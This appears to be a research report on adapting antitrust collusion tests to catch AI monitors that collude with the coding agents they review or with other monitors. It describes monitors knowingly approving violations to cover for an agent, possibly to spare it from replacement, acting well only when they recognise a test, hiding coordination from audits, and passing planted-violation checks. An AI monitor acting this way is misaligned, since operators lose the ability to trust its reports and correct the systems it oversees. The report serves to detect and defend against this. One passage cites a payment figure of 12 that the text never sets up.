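# Using antitrust collusion tests to catch colluding AI monitors

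## Cartels, AI monitors and the tests in question

Collusion is cooperation between parties whose independence someone else relies on. Buyers rely on sellers to compete, so sellers who secretly agree on a price collude against them. Economists and competition authorities have spent decades developing tests to detect such agreements. Organisations that use one AI system to check another's work now face a similar problem, because the checker may cover for the system it checks or for another checker. Antitrust tests are an obvious candidate for detecting this, but economists designed them for firms that seek profit and try to avoid fines, a description that may not fit AI systems.

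### Cartels and tacit collusion

A cartel is a group of competing firms that conspire to fix prices, rig bids or divide up a market. Suppose two petrol stations that would each charge 1.50 euros a litre under competition agree to charge 1.70. Each has a reason to cheat, because at 1.65 it would take most of the other's customers. The agreement survives only if each station can notice cheating and punish it, for instance by charging very low prices for a while. Economists therefore tend to define collusion by this pattern of reward and punishment, as Chassang and Ortner explain in their review of the field, *Regulating Collusion* (2022).

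Firms collude explicitly when they agree to keep prices high, whether in a meeting, a letter or a phone call. They collude tacitly when they sustain the same high prices without an agreement, by watching and matching each other's moves. Buyers lose the same amount either way, but competition law generally requires some form of agreement, so it mostly doesn't cover purely tacit collusion.

This gap long seemed tolerable because firms find it hard to coordinate without talking and mistakes are expensive. Pricing algorithms changed that. They track rivals' prices and adjust their own, sometimes within seconds, and some learn by trial and error which prices are most profitable. Calvano and colleagues (2020) simulated several such learners in a standard pricing game. The programs could not communicate and nobody had told them to collude, yet they settled on prices above the competitive level.

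Evidence from real markets supports this. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a study of collusion among language models, summarises findings that where two German petrol stations competed, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. If the software had merely been better at pricing, a single adopter should have gained too. The rise seems to come from the interaction of the two programs, so an inspector who studied either station alone could have missed it.

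How often this happens is still in dispute. The OECD's *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025) separates cases in which software carries out a human agreement from cases in which programs learn to collude by themselves. Prosecutors have won cases of the first kind, such as one against poster sellers on Amazon who wrote their price-fixing agreement into code. There have been hardly any legal cases of the second kind, and businesses consulted by Japan's competition authority called parallel conduct by algorithms "somewhat unrealistic". Courts are also considering arrangements that lie between the two. In July 2026, a US appeals court revived a lawsuit by hotel guests in Atlantic City (*Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc*, Third Circuit). They allege that competing casino-hotels fed private price and occupancy data into the same software and charged the rate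 it recommended about 90% of the time.

### Agents, monitors and operators

A monitoring setup has three roles. The agent is the AI system that does the work. The monitor is an AI system that reviews the agent's output and approves or flags it. The operator is the person or organisation that runs both and wants the monitor to flag any output that breaks the operator's rules (a violation).

Operators delegate the checking because people cannot keep up with the volume. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex created more than 400,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) in two months, and that AI reviewers now routinely screen such changes. Industry reports claim that these reviewers can handle 80% of pull requests in open-source projects with no human involved.

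AI developers also watch their own agents in this way. According to the trade publication IT Brief UK, OpenAI runs a monitor over the coding agents its staff use internally. The monitor reviews each interaction within 30 minutes of it ending, assigns it a category and a severity level, and alerts human teams. Over five months it covered tens of millions of coding sessions, and no real conversation triggered the highest severity level. This is good news if the monitor reports what it finds, but the result alone can't show that it does, since a monitor that hid the agents' misconduct would also report no such cases.

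Two forms of collusion could spoil such a setup. In monitor–agent collusion, a monitor knowingly lets through violations by the agent it checks. A monitor that fails to recognise a violation is not colluding and needs a different remedy. In monitor–monitor collusion, two or more monitors coordinate their verdicts against the operator. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026), a study of tools for detecting collusion inside AI models, lists earlier reports of collusion among AI trading agents, among agents whose training pitted them against an overseer, and among agents that review each other's work.

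This report uses one example throughout. A coding agent submits 1,000 changes a week to a company's software. Two monitors, A and B, each read every change and approve or flag it. The operator's staff can read about 20 changes a week, so most of what A and B approve goes live without a person reading it. Suppose the agent submits a change that quietly switches off a security log, which the operator's rules forbid. If A recognises the violation but approves the change anyway, this is monitor–agent collusion, and B may still catch the change. If A and B coordinate to approve it, the second monitor adds no protection against it, and the operator can only catch it if it is among the 20 or so changes that staff read that week.

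### Five tools from antitrust

Competition economists and authorities use five main tools that might carry over to this setting. The uses with A and B are hypothetical.

- A deviation probe forces a change on one party and watches how the other responds, as an investigator might watch whether a sudden price cut by one firm provokes retaliation from its rival. The operator could try a partner swap, a deviation probe that pairs monitor A with an agent it has not worked or trained with, and see whether A's verdicts change.
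- An outcome screen is a statistical search for result patterns that are unlikely without collusion, such as construction firms that take turns at submitting the winning bid. The operator could compare how often A and B approve the same violations with a baseline, the behaviour to expect if nobody colludes.
- An audit of a party's own decisions asks whether a firm's prices make sense as an attempt to earn the most it could, given what its rivals actually charged. The operator could ask in the same way whether A's verdicts make sense for a monitor that is trying to flag violations.
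- A communication audit searches messages, logs or internal states for evidence of coordination. With firms that means emails and telephone records, while with A and B it can extend to the numbers that each model computes internally.
- Leniency offers immunity or a smaller penalty to the first member of a cartel that confesses. The operator would have to find something that A wants enough to report B.

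Economists disagree about which of these best suits pricing software. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) contrasts Harrington (2018), who favours examining an algorithm's code and testing it live, with Hartline and colleagues (2024, 2025), who propose a statistical test that needs only the algorithm's output. An operator can use both approaches on its own monitors, although a language model's "code" consists of billions of numbers that nobody can read like a program.

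### How to score a monitor and a test

A monitor's miss rate is the share of true violations that it approves. If 40 of the 1,000 weekly changes are violations and monitor A approves 6 of them, its miss rate is 15%. Its recall, the share of violations that it catches, is 85%. To calculate either figure, the operator needs to know which changes are violations, and with only 20 hand checks a week it mostly doesn't. One way to solve this is to use planted violations, which the operator knows are violations because it inserted them as tests.

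A collusion test itself needs to be scored on its recall, the share of colluding monitors it flags, and its false-alarm rate, the share of honest monitors it flags. Suppose an operator runs 100 monitors, 10 of which collude, and the test flags 8 of the colluding monitors and 9 of the 90 honest ones. Its recall is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 10%, but 9 of its 17 flags are wrong. If collusion were rarer, a larger share of the flags would be wrong, even with the same recall and false-alarm rate.

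Many tests produce a suspicion score instead of a yes or no, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-alarm rate. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen guilty case scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. For example, if two guilty cases score 0.9 and 0.4 and three innocent cases score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the guilty case scores higher in five of the six possible guilty-innocent pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83.

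Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, tested whether an overseer can tell that an AI agent is about to reveal a secret under pressure from another agent. He used an activation probe, a small classifier trained on the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer. With the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless calls to the model, the probe caught 82% of the calls that leaked the secret. A second AI model that judged the same calls without special training caught 26% at a similar flag rate. On another model, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.91.

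Whether a false-alarm rate of 5% is low enough depends on how many flags the operator's staff can check. If a test examined each of the 1,000 weekly changes for signs of collusion, and nearly all were innocent, a 5% rate would produce about 50 false flags a week, while the staff check only 20 changes by hand. A 1% rate would produce about 10, and a 0.1% rate about 1. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* therefore evaluates its detector at 1% and 0.1%. A high AUROC does not guarantee good recall at false-alarm rates this low.

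### A map of anti-collusion mechanisms

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) is the broadest attempt so far to apply human institutions' anti-collusion methods to AI. It sorts these methods into five families and proposes counterparts for systems of interacting AI agents.

| Family | Among people and firms | Proposed for AI systems |
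|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Fines, exclusion from contracts, prison | Lower rewards, loss of tools or channels, exclusion from the system |
| Leniency and whistleblowing | Immunity for the first to confess, rewards for informants | Rewards for agents that report, dedicated whistleblower agents |
| Monitoring and auditing | Audits, statistical screens | Full logs, overseer agents, triggered and random audits |
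| Market design | Sealed bids, limits on signalling, help for new entrants | Restricted communication, partial information, a mix of different models |
| Governance | Declarations, oversight bodies, staff rotation | Documentation, separate oversight teams, rotation of models and partners, staged deployment, shutdown |

One case shows how the sanction and leniency families work together, with the threat of a fine giving firms a reason to seek immunity. Idowu and colleagues recount that in 2016 the European Commission fined several truck makers 2.93 billion euros for coordinating their prices for years. MAN, which had revealed the cartel, received full immunity and so avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros.

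Deviation probes, outcome screens, decision audits and communication audits are all forms of monitoring and auditing. The partner swap also borrows from governance, where agencies rotate inspectors so that none grows too familiar with the firms they inspect. Sanctions and market design aim to deter or prevent collusion, so they matter here mainly where a detection tool depends on them.

Idowu and colleagues describe their work as conceptual, and much of the evidence they cite concerns prices. In a simulation by Chica and colleagues (2024), for example, learning programs colluded less as the penalty for pricing above the market average grew, and nearly stopped when the penalty was large. A monitor's verdicts have no market average to exceed, so the operator would have to decide what counts as suspicious before applying a similar penalty.

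A more serious gap for this report is that the map mostly treats AI overseers as part of the solution. Idowu and colleagues assume that overseers "have no stake in the primary reward" and so have no reason to collude. When the monitor itself is under suspicion, the main problem is "meta-level collusion", in which working agents corrupt the systems that oversee them. Idowu and colleagues raise this possibility only briefly, as one of several open governance problems.

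### Incentives, observability and the strength of the adversary

How well each tool carries over from firms to AI monitors will depend on what the colluders want, what the investigator can see, and how well the colluders can hide.

Firms collude for profit, and authorities deter them with fines. It is much less clear what monitor A would gain from approving a bad change, or what it would lose if the operator found out. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes experiments in which AI agents were told that someone would monitor their behaviour, their written reasoning or both. Collusion generally became only slightly less severe, and in one condition it became significantly worse. The agents were making market decisions, so the result may not transfer to monitors, but it suggests that an operator should not count on the threat of detection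 to deter monitors as it deters cartels.

The operator of AI monitors can observe much more than a competition authority can. The authority cannot read an executive's thoughts, but an investigator can run an algorithm in realistic situations and see what it would do, a point Chassang and Ortner credit to Harrington. The operator can show monitor A the same change a hundred times, replace its partner and record its activations without a court order. But the operator lacks a baseline for honest behavior. Economists have models of costs and demand that indicate roughly what prices competition would produce, while nobody has a comparable theory of what two honest AI reviewers would approve. Monitors built from similar training data may also often agree without coordinating.

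Cartels adapt to the tests that authorities use, and AI monitors might do so faster and more skilfully. Chassang and Ortner base their warning about inspecting algorithms on the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran software that kept emissions low in tests but not in normal driving. A capable monitor might likewise behave well whenever it recognises a test. Communication audits could also fail, because in theory two AI systems can hide messages so well that no one could find them by reading the text alone. How close current models come to either ability is an empirical question, and the answer may change with each new model that an operator installs as A or B.

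## Collusion, shared mistakes and favouritism

Suppose the operator discovers that monitor A approved the change that switched off the security log. The record contains only the verdict "approve", which could have at least five causes, including collusion.

### What counts as collusion

Idowu and colleagues describe collusion as a coordinated departure from the rules by several actors who gain an advantage at the expense of others. Since it is unclear what a monitor would gain, a definition for monitors works better if it rests on things that an operator could in principle test. A monitor colludes with an agent when:

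- it recognises that the agent's output breaks the operator's rules;
- it approves the output anyway, without the operator's permission; and
- it does so to cover for the agent, so it would have flagged the same output from a source that it had no reason to protect.

A monitor "recognises" a violation if it has identified it by the time it gives its verdict, for example if its written reasoning names the fault. The term implies nothing about consciousness. The last condition excludes a monitor that knowingly approves everything from everyone, which is useless but isn't protecting anyone in particular. In monitor–monitor collusion, A approves a violation it recognises because it expects B to approve it too, and would otherwise flag it. This includes tacit collusion, in which the two exchange no messages.

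With this definition, the five possible causes of A's approval come apart.

A may miss the fault through ordinary error. Perhaps the setting that disables the log is in a file that A never received, or A doesn't know what the setting does.

A may miss the violation for the same reason the agent did. If both models learned from public code in which developers often disable this log, the agent may write the change without treating it as a violation, and A may approve it. Both models then fail in the same way, as they would if they had coordinated, but this isn't collusion because neither recognised the violation.

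A may be judging its own work. Some operators use one model as both agent and monitor, and models tend to rate their own output too favourably. This leniency seems to affect the judgement itself, so A rates the change as less risky than it is. If so, A is not hiding a risk it has recognised, and its favouritism is not collusion.

Someone may have told A to approve. If the operator's settings say that changes to logging need no review, A is doing what the operator asked. If the instruction came from the agent and A believed it came from the operator, the agent has deceived A. Following the instruction is collusion only if A recognises that it has no authority and follows it to cover for the agent. Communication audits are meant to determine whether A was following an instruction or made the decision itself.

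Finally, A may collude by knowingly approving the violation to cover for the agent, perhaps to save another AI model from replacement.

Real cases will often be less clear. A might put the chance of a violation at 40% and let a bias towards the agent decide the verdict. Idowu and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to prove whether a language model intended to coordinate or found a strategy that worked by chance.

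### Parallel conduct and plus factors

Courts have struggled with a similar ambiguity in competition law for decades. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp explains that all three require an agreement between independent actors. Tacit collusion, which lawyers call conscious parallelism, involves no such agreement.

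*Plus Factors and Agreement in Antitrust Law* (Kovacic, Marshall and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the problem with two firms that make the same product for $10 a unit and would jointly earn the most by charging $25. The firms communicate only by announcing prices to their customers. After some rounds of undercutting and retaliation, both settle on $25. A court that wanted to stop this couldn't sensibly order a firm to ignore its rival's prices.

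Courts therefore look beyond parallel conduct for "plus factors", evidence that would be unlikely if the firms were acting independently. The Third Circuit lists three main types: a motive to conspire, conduct against a firm's own interest, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as exchanged assurances. Kovacic and colleagues add extraordinary profits, regular opportunities to communicate and contrived explanations for suspicious conduct.

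The Atlantic City hotel case shows how courts use them. The guests allege that the casino-hotels rented 5% fewer rooms in 2022 than in 2019 but charged 25% more for them. The Third Circuit noted that in a market with few sellers, a motive to collude and apparent self-sacrifice may show only that each firm expects its rivals to match any price cut. But casino-hotels make most of their money from gambling, so when a room is empty they also lose gambling revenue. Keeping prices high made sense only if each hotel could trust the others not to undercut it, and the judges could "think of no other explanation". The ruling lets the lawsuit proceed, but the guests still have to prove their claims.

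A similar lawsuit, *Gibson v. Cendyn*, over Las Vegas hotels that used the same software, failed in August 2025. The Ninth Circuit held that competitors do not break the law merely by each adopting similar pricing tools, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025). Hovenkamp thinks the court was wrong, and points out that the hotels followed the software's recommendations most of the time. Another law firm, Mayer Brown (2026), suggests the two rulings may not conflict.

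If an operator builds A and B on the same underlying model, that model could explain why their verdicts match, so a match is weak evidence of collusion. The Third Circuit distinguished between firms that use the same software separately and firms that pool private data through it. For monitors, it would similarly matter whether A can see B's verdict before giving its own.

No published study appears to have tested plus factors on AI monitors, so the comparisons here are this report's own analysis. Motive is hard to apply because a monitor has no profits to examine, and extraordinary profits have no obvious counterpart for the same reason. Conduct against self-interest is easier to apply if the operator considers the monitor's task instead of its interest. A acts against its task when it approves a fault that it reliably flags elsewhere. A contrived business explanation resembles a written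 justification that doesn't fit the change under review. An abrupt break with past practice, which the hotel guests also allege, would correspond to a miss rate that jumps soon after A and B begin to share a log.

Kovacic and colleagues complain that courts rarely rank plus factors by strength. They propose Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Where C stands for collusion and F for the plus factor:

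P(C given F) = P(F given C) × P(C) / [P(F given C) × P(C) + P(F given not C) × P(not C)]

One example from Kovacic and colleagues is a sales policy of "price before volume", which rewards sales staff for keeping prices high rather than for winning customers. Suppose the probability of a cartel is 25% before the policy is considered, and 15% of cartels adopt it. If only 1% of honest firms adopt it too, finding the policy raises the probability of a cartel to 83%. If 15% of honest firms do, the probability stays at 25%. Kovacic and colleagues use the term "super plus factor" for evidence that strongly suggests explicit collusion.

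The operator therefore most needs to know how often honest monitors show the suspicious pattern. Suppose it initially puts the chance that A colludes at 5%. It then finds that A approves a certain fault in its partner's code but flags the same fault in a stranger's, which 80% of colluding monitors would do. The probability of collusion rises to 81% if 1% of honest monitors would do the same, but to only 12% if 30% would.

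Several factors together can make a strong case, but CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Plus Factors in Price-Fixing Litigation* (2021) reports that courts in dozens of cases dismissed each one as insufficient on its own. An operator should avoid this mistake, but should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If A and B run on the same model, that may innocently explain both their matching verdicts and their matching justifications.

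### Leniency towards a model's own work

A model may favour a partner without colluding because the partner is the same model. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether models judge an action differently when it appears to be their own, using ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and four coding and tool-use datasets. In the baseline condition, the model rated the correctness or risk of an action presented in a user message in a new conversation. In the other conditions, the model either produced and rated the action in a single response, or rated it in answer to a follow-up question. There, the action's position in the conversation, not an explicit statement, implied that the model was its author.

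For one coding task, the researchers checked the ratings against software tests that showed which patches (code changes) worked. When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a new conversation, its ratings separated working from failing patches almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when it rated them in a follow-up and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated them in one response. The inflation was larger for failing patches, the ones a monitor needs to catch.

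The bias sometimes had a large effect on safety judgements. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve insecure patches that the researchers had induced them to write. In a simulation with confidential emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals towards harsher ratings were five to ten times rarer. Letting a model reason more did not consistently reduce the bias.

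One result suggests that this is not a model deliberately protecting itself. When the researchers told a model in a new conversation that it had written the patch, its average rating on a ten-point scale typically stayed within half a point of the rating it gave when they named another author or none. A monitor deliberately covering for its own work should have become more lenient when told the work was its own. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the model may not have believed the statement. Khullar and colleagues think it unlikely that the bias has the same cause as deliberate collusion, and they compare it to the human tendency to defend a choice already made. They also note that their tasks were simple and that results may differ in long working sessions.

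The bias can mislead an operator looking for collusion. If A runs on the same model as the agent and reviews changes in the same conversation, it may approve that agent's faults and flag another agent's without colluding. Khullar and colleagues conclude that collusion-like failures "may not be decisive evidence of scheming", meaning deliberate deception by an AI system.

The bias can also make a monitor look better in testing than it is in use. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the formats that had distorted GPT-5's own ratings, its AUROC was 0.99. An operator that tested a monitor only on stored patches from other models could therefore miss the bias. An easy remedy is to move the patch to a new conversation, which avoids most of the bias.

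### Mistakes that models share

A new conversation does nothing about shared blind spots. To measure them, the operator first has to remove the agreement that comes from accuracy alone. If two models each answer 90% of questions correctly and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82%. Error consistency, a measure that researchers first used on image classifiers, corrects for this:

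k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means that both models are right or both are wrong. If the two models agreed on 91% of questions, and chance alone would produce 82% agreement, k would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, or half of the agreement possible beyond chance.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refine this measure for multiple-choice questions. Their version, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), counts two wrong answers as agreement only if they are the same answer, and it takes account of how confident each model is. For each question, it multiplies the probabilities that the two models assign to each option and adds up the products. The average over all questions is the observed agreement. For questions with m options, the expected agreement is:

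p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) / (m − 1)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models assign to the correct answer. CAPA uses the same formula as k. A value of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracies would, and a positive value means that they agree more often. For monitors that only approve or flag, without confidence scores, CAPA reduces to error consistency because each verdict can be wrong in only one way. An operator could calculate it from A's and B's verdicts on planted violations and changes known to be harmless.

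Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, and its cause is still unknown.

They also found that AI judges give higher marks to models that resemble them. Nine judges marked free-text answers from other models without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Across the judges, the correlation between a model's score and its similarity to the judge averaged 0.84. With accuracy held constant, it was still between 0.35 and 0.65. This may be favouritism, but shared mistakes could also produce it, because a judge that makes the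 same mistake as the model it marks will accept the wrong answer as right.

Newer studies support the main finding. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that more accurate models make more strongly correlated errors. In its most striking case, two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

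An operator may therefore gain little by adding monitors and counting their votes. On 98.4% of the legal questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, which suggests having staff check any change that at least one monitor flags instead. This would catch more violations, but it could also raise more false alarms than staff have time to check.

Agreement between models from different companies doesn't prove that they are independent. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models failed six of the questions, and the wrong answers that GPT-4.1 shared with the Claude models tended to be confident. The sample was small, and one comparison, with 12 shared errors, was not statistically significant.

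How much similarity is suspicious depends on the baseline. CAPA assumes that independent models would spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. But if one wrong option is especially plausible, unrelated models will choose it too. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore uses a baseline that accounts for how often other models give the same wrong answer to a question. An operator could similarly compare the violations that A and B both miss with those missed by monitors unconnected to either. This is a fairer test for collusion, but it doesn't show whether the monitors are safe to rely on. If every available monitor overlooks the same kind of violation, the test won't flag A and B, and the violation will still go live.

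Most of this evidence comes from exam questions, and Goel and colleagues tested models that are now old. An operator would have to test its own monitors to find out how strongly current models' errors overlap when they review code.

### Why the cause matters when the harm is the same

An operator may object that it does not need to know why A approved the change, since the security log is off either way. The operator could measure A's miss rate, replace A if the rate is too high, and avoid an argument about intent that it may never settle.

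This is partly right. The law requires an agreement for reasons that mostly don't apply to an operator. A mistaken finding against a firm can lead to triple damages or prison, and Kovacic and colleagues argue that courts demand stronger evidence because such penalties are so severe. They suggest a lighter burden of proof where the remedy only changes future conduct. By that reasoning, an operator can act on weak suspicion when the remedy is minor, such as preventing A from seeing B's verdicts. It can also make one party ignore the other, which a court can't do with firms.

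But the operator still has to choose a remedy, and the right one depends on the cause.

| Why A approves the violation | Collusion? | What should change the verdict | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can't see the fault | No | Supplying the missing file or knowledge | Provide more context, retrain A or use a stronger model |
| It shares the agent's blind spot | No | Pointing out the fault, whoever wrote the change | Add a monitor that makes different mistakes |
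| It judges its own work leniently | No | Moving the change to a new conversation | Separate the review from the work |
| It follows an instruction | Only if it knows that the instruction has no authority and follows it to cover for the agent | Removing the instruction | Correct the instructions or block their source |
| It recognises the fault and covers for the agent | Yes | Removing its reason to protect the agent, unless it suspects a test | Replace A or separate it from the agent, then recheck past approvals |

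The wrong remedy can waste effort or make the problem worse. Retraining a monitor on the violations it missed may help if it couldn't recognise them, but a colluding monitor already can, so the training adds no skill and might teach it which violations the operator looks for. Replacing A with another copy of the same model won't remove a shared blind spot, and may not remove a tendency to collude.

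The cause also determines whether the operator can trust the miss rate. If A misses 15% of planted violations because it can't detect them, it will probably miss about 15% of similar real ones. But if A colludes and can tell which violations are planted, it could catch all of those and still approve its partner's real ones. Its measured miss rate would then be zero, giving the operator no reason to replace it.

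The operator should therefore test the innocent causes first, because that takes less work. The operator can show A the same change in a new conversation, remove any instructions that might explain the approval, and ask A directly whether the change disables a security log. If A answers correctly but still approves the change, ignorance is an unlikely explanation. The operator would then need to vary who wrote the change, without A noticing the test.

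## Why colluders stay loyal, and whether AI monitors have the same reasons

A monitor that recognises a violation and still approves it must have some reason to protect its partner. The operator needs to know that reason because several antitrust tools depend on it. For example, a deviation probe looks for retaliation, and leniency offers an escape from a penalty. Both are of little use against colluders who fear neither retaliation nor penalties. Economists have mainly studied two reasons for loyalty: fear of retaliation, which holds cartels together, and bribes, which keep inspectors quiet. AI systems might also protect each other because they share a goal.

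### Fear of retaliation

Suppose two petrol stations each earn €10,000 a week while both keep to an agreed high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns €15,000 for one week. The other then notices and returns to the competitive price for good, which leaves both with €5,000 a week.

Whether cheating pays depends on how much a station cares about later weeks. Economists express this as a discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 by which a firm multiplies next week's profit to compare it with this week's. A firm has a low δ if it is impatient or expects the market to disappear soon. Staying loyal forever is worth:

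10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10 / (1 − δ)

Cheating now is worth:

15 + 5δ + 5δ² + … = 15 + 5δ / (1 − δ)

The cartel is stable if loyalty is worth at least as much as cheating. Putting general terms in place of the numbers and multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives:

collusive profit ≥ (1 − δ) × deviation profit + δ × competitive profit

Solving for δ gives the standard condition:

δ ≥ (deviation profit − collusive profit) / (deviation profit − competitive profit)

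For the petrol stations, this threshold is (15 − 10) / (15 − 5) = 0.5. If δ is 0.9, loyalty is worth 100 and cheating 60, so the cartel holds. If δ is 0.3, loyalty is worth about 14.3 and cheating about 17.1, so the cartel breaks down.

The condition also shows why colluders need to see what their partners do. If the other station took two weeks to notice the lower price, the cheat would earn 15 twice before the punishment began. Loyalty would then require δ² to be at least 0.5, which means a δ of at least 0.71.

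No published study appears to have measured these quantities for AI monitors, so this paragraph applies the condition to monitors A and B by reasoning alone. For A, cheating on B means flagging a violation that B has approved. The cartel model explains A's loyalty only if A would gain from the flag, B would detect it, and B could later make A worse off. A monitor that reviews each change in a new conversation, with no record of earlier verdicts, cannot punish an earlier flag.

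The conditions are easier to meet if A and B share a log, or if a developer trains them together over many rounds, as Calvano and colleagues did with their pricing programs. Later researchers have questioned, though, whether the punishments such programs learn would deter cheating. An operator can remove most of the conditions with little effort by hiding each monitor's verdicts from the other and clearing both monitors' memories between reviews. If A and B still coordinate after that, fear of retaliation probably isn't the reason.

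### Bribes and threats

Cartel members are equals, while a monitor and the agent it checks have different jobs. A better model for this relationship is the corrupt inspector, which economists have studied since Jean Tirole published a formal version in 1986. In Tirole's model, a principal hires an agent to do the work and a supervisor who sometimes finds proof of something the agent wants to hide. The supervisor can suppress this proof but can't forge it. The agent will pay to prevent a report, up to the amount the report would cost it.

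The principal can respond by paying the supervisor more than 12 for each report. Under Tirole's assumptions, no other scheme does better than setting rewards that make bribes pointless. *Scotch Poker slides* (2023), a seminar presentation, gives a simple case. A government will let a developer build on a site unless its inspector finds endangered species there. If a cover-up would give the developer and inspector a gain of 1 to share, the government can prevent it by paying the inspector slightly more than 1 to report the evidence.

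High rewards are expensive, so *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2018) examines whether the principal can do better by making the reward unpredictable. Suppose again that a report would cost the agent 12. If the monitor always earns 6 for a report, the agent can offer slightly more than 6 and the monitor will accept every time. Now suppose the principal sets the reward at either 2 or 10, with equal probability, and tells only the monitor which it is. An offer of slightly more than 10 always works but saves the agent less than 2. An offer of slightly more than 2 works only half the time, but saves the agent nearly 10 when it does, so it saves nearly 5 on average. The agent therefore makes the low offer, and the monitor reports half of the violations, although the average reward is still 6. Ortner and Chassang caution that random rewards do not always help, because their effect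 depends on what the agent and the monitor already hide from each other, which the principal can't observe.

An agent can also credibly threaten to retaliate against a monitor that reports it, a case Chassang and Padró i Miquel study. Such threats are easier to make when the authority intervenes after every report, because the agent then knows from each intervention that the monitor has reported it.

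It is unclear what a coding agent could offer a monitor or threaten it with. The clearest case is mutual review, in which two AI systems check each other's work and can trade approvals. An agent might also control something the monitor needs for its own task, such as access to a tool. If neither applies, monitor A has no reason under the bribery model to cover for the agent.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

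Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when an authority changes the incentives of real inspectors. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit yearly audits by private firms. The plants choose and pay these auditors, so an auditor that reports high pollution risks losing a client. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, well below the estimated cost of taking the measurements, and some auditors had apparently stopped taking them.

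The experiment covered 473 plants, about half of which the researchers assigned at random to a new system with four parts:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without announcing their visits.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

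Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, and many of these false readings were just below it. The new system reduced such false readings by about 80%. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and these auditors also reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that their false reports came from incentives, not a lack of skill. Duflo and colleagues could not measure how much each part of the system contributed, because they introduced them all together. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Without repeat measurements, for example, a plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor. They also cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only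 when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

An operator can copy two parts of this system almost exactly by assigning monitors to agents at random and having staff re-read a random sample of approved changes. It could plant violations instead of re-reading. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Rahman (2012) in which the principal secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports the change. In Gujarat they repeated the measurements instead, because pollution already varies by itself.

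Pay is harder to reproduce in AI monitors, because a deployed monitor earns nothing and the nearest equivalent is the reward a developer uses to train it. But if programming teams can choose their own AI reviewer and replace any that flags too much, lenient reviewers will spread, just as lenient auditors did under the old Gujarat system. This could happen without any monitor having a goal, and it wouldn't count as collusion, but it would still produce false approvals.

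### A goal in common

Threats and bribes matter only to a party that would otherwise be tempted to defect. In the petrol station example, suppose undercutting earned only 8 in the first week instead of 15. The required δ would be (8 − 10) / (8 − 5), which is negative, so even an owner who cared nothing about future profits would stay loyal.

Copies of one AI model could be in this position because they have the same training and may have the same goals. But the same kind of goal isn't enough. Both petrol stations want profit, which is why they cheat each other, and two copies that each want a high score for themselves could be rivals in the same way. The temptation to cheat disappears only if the copies want the same result, such as keeping a particular agent in use. They then wouldn't need to watch each other, punish anyone or exchange favours.

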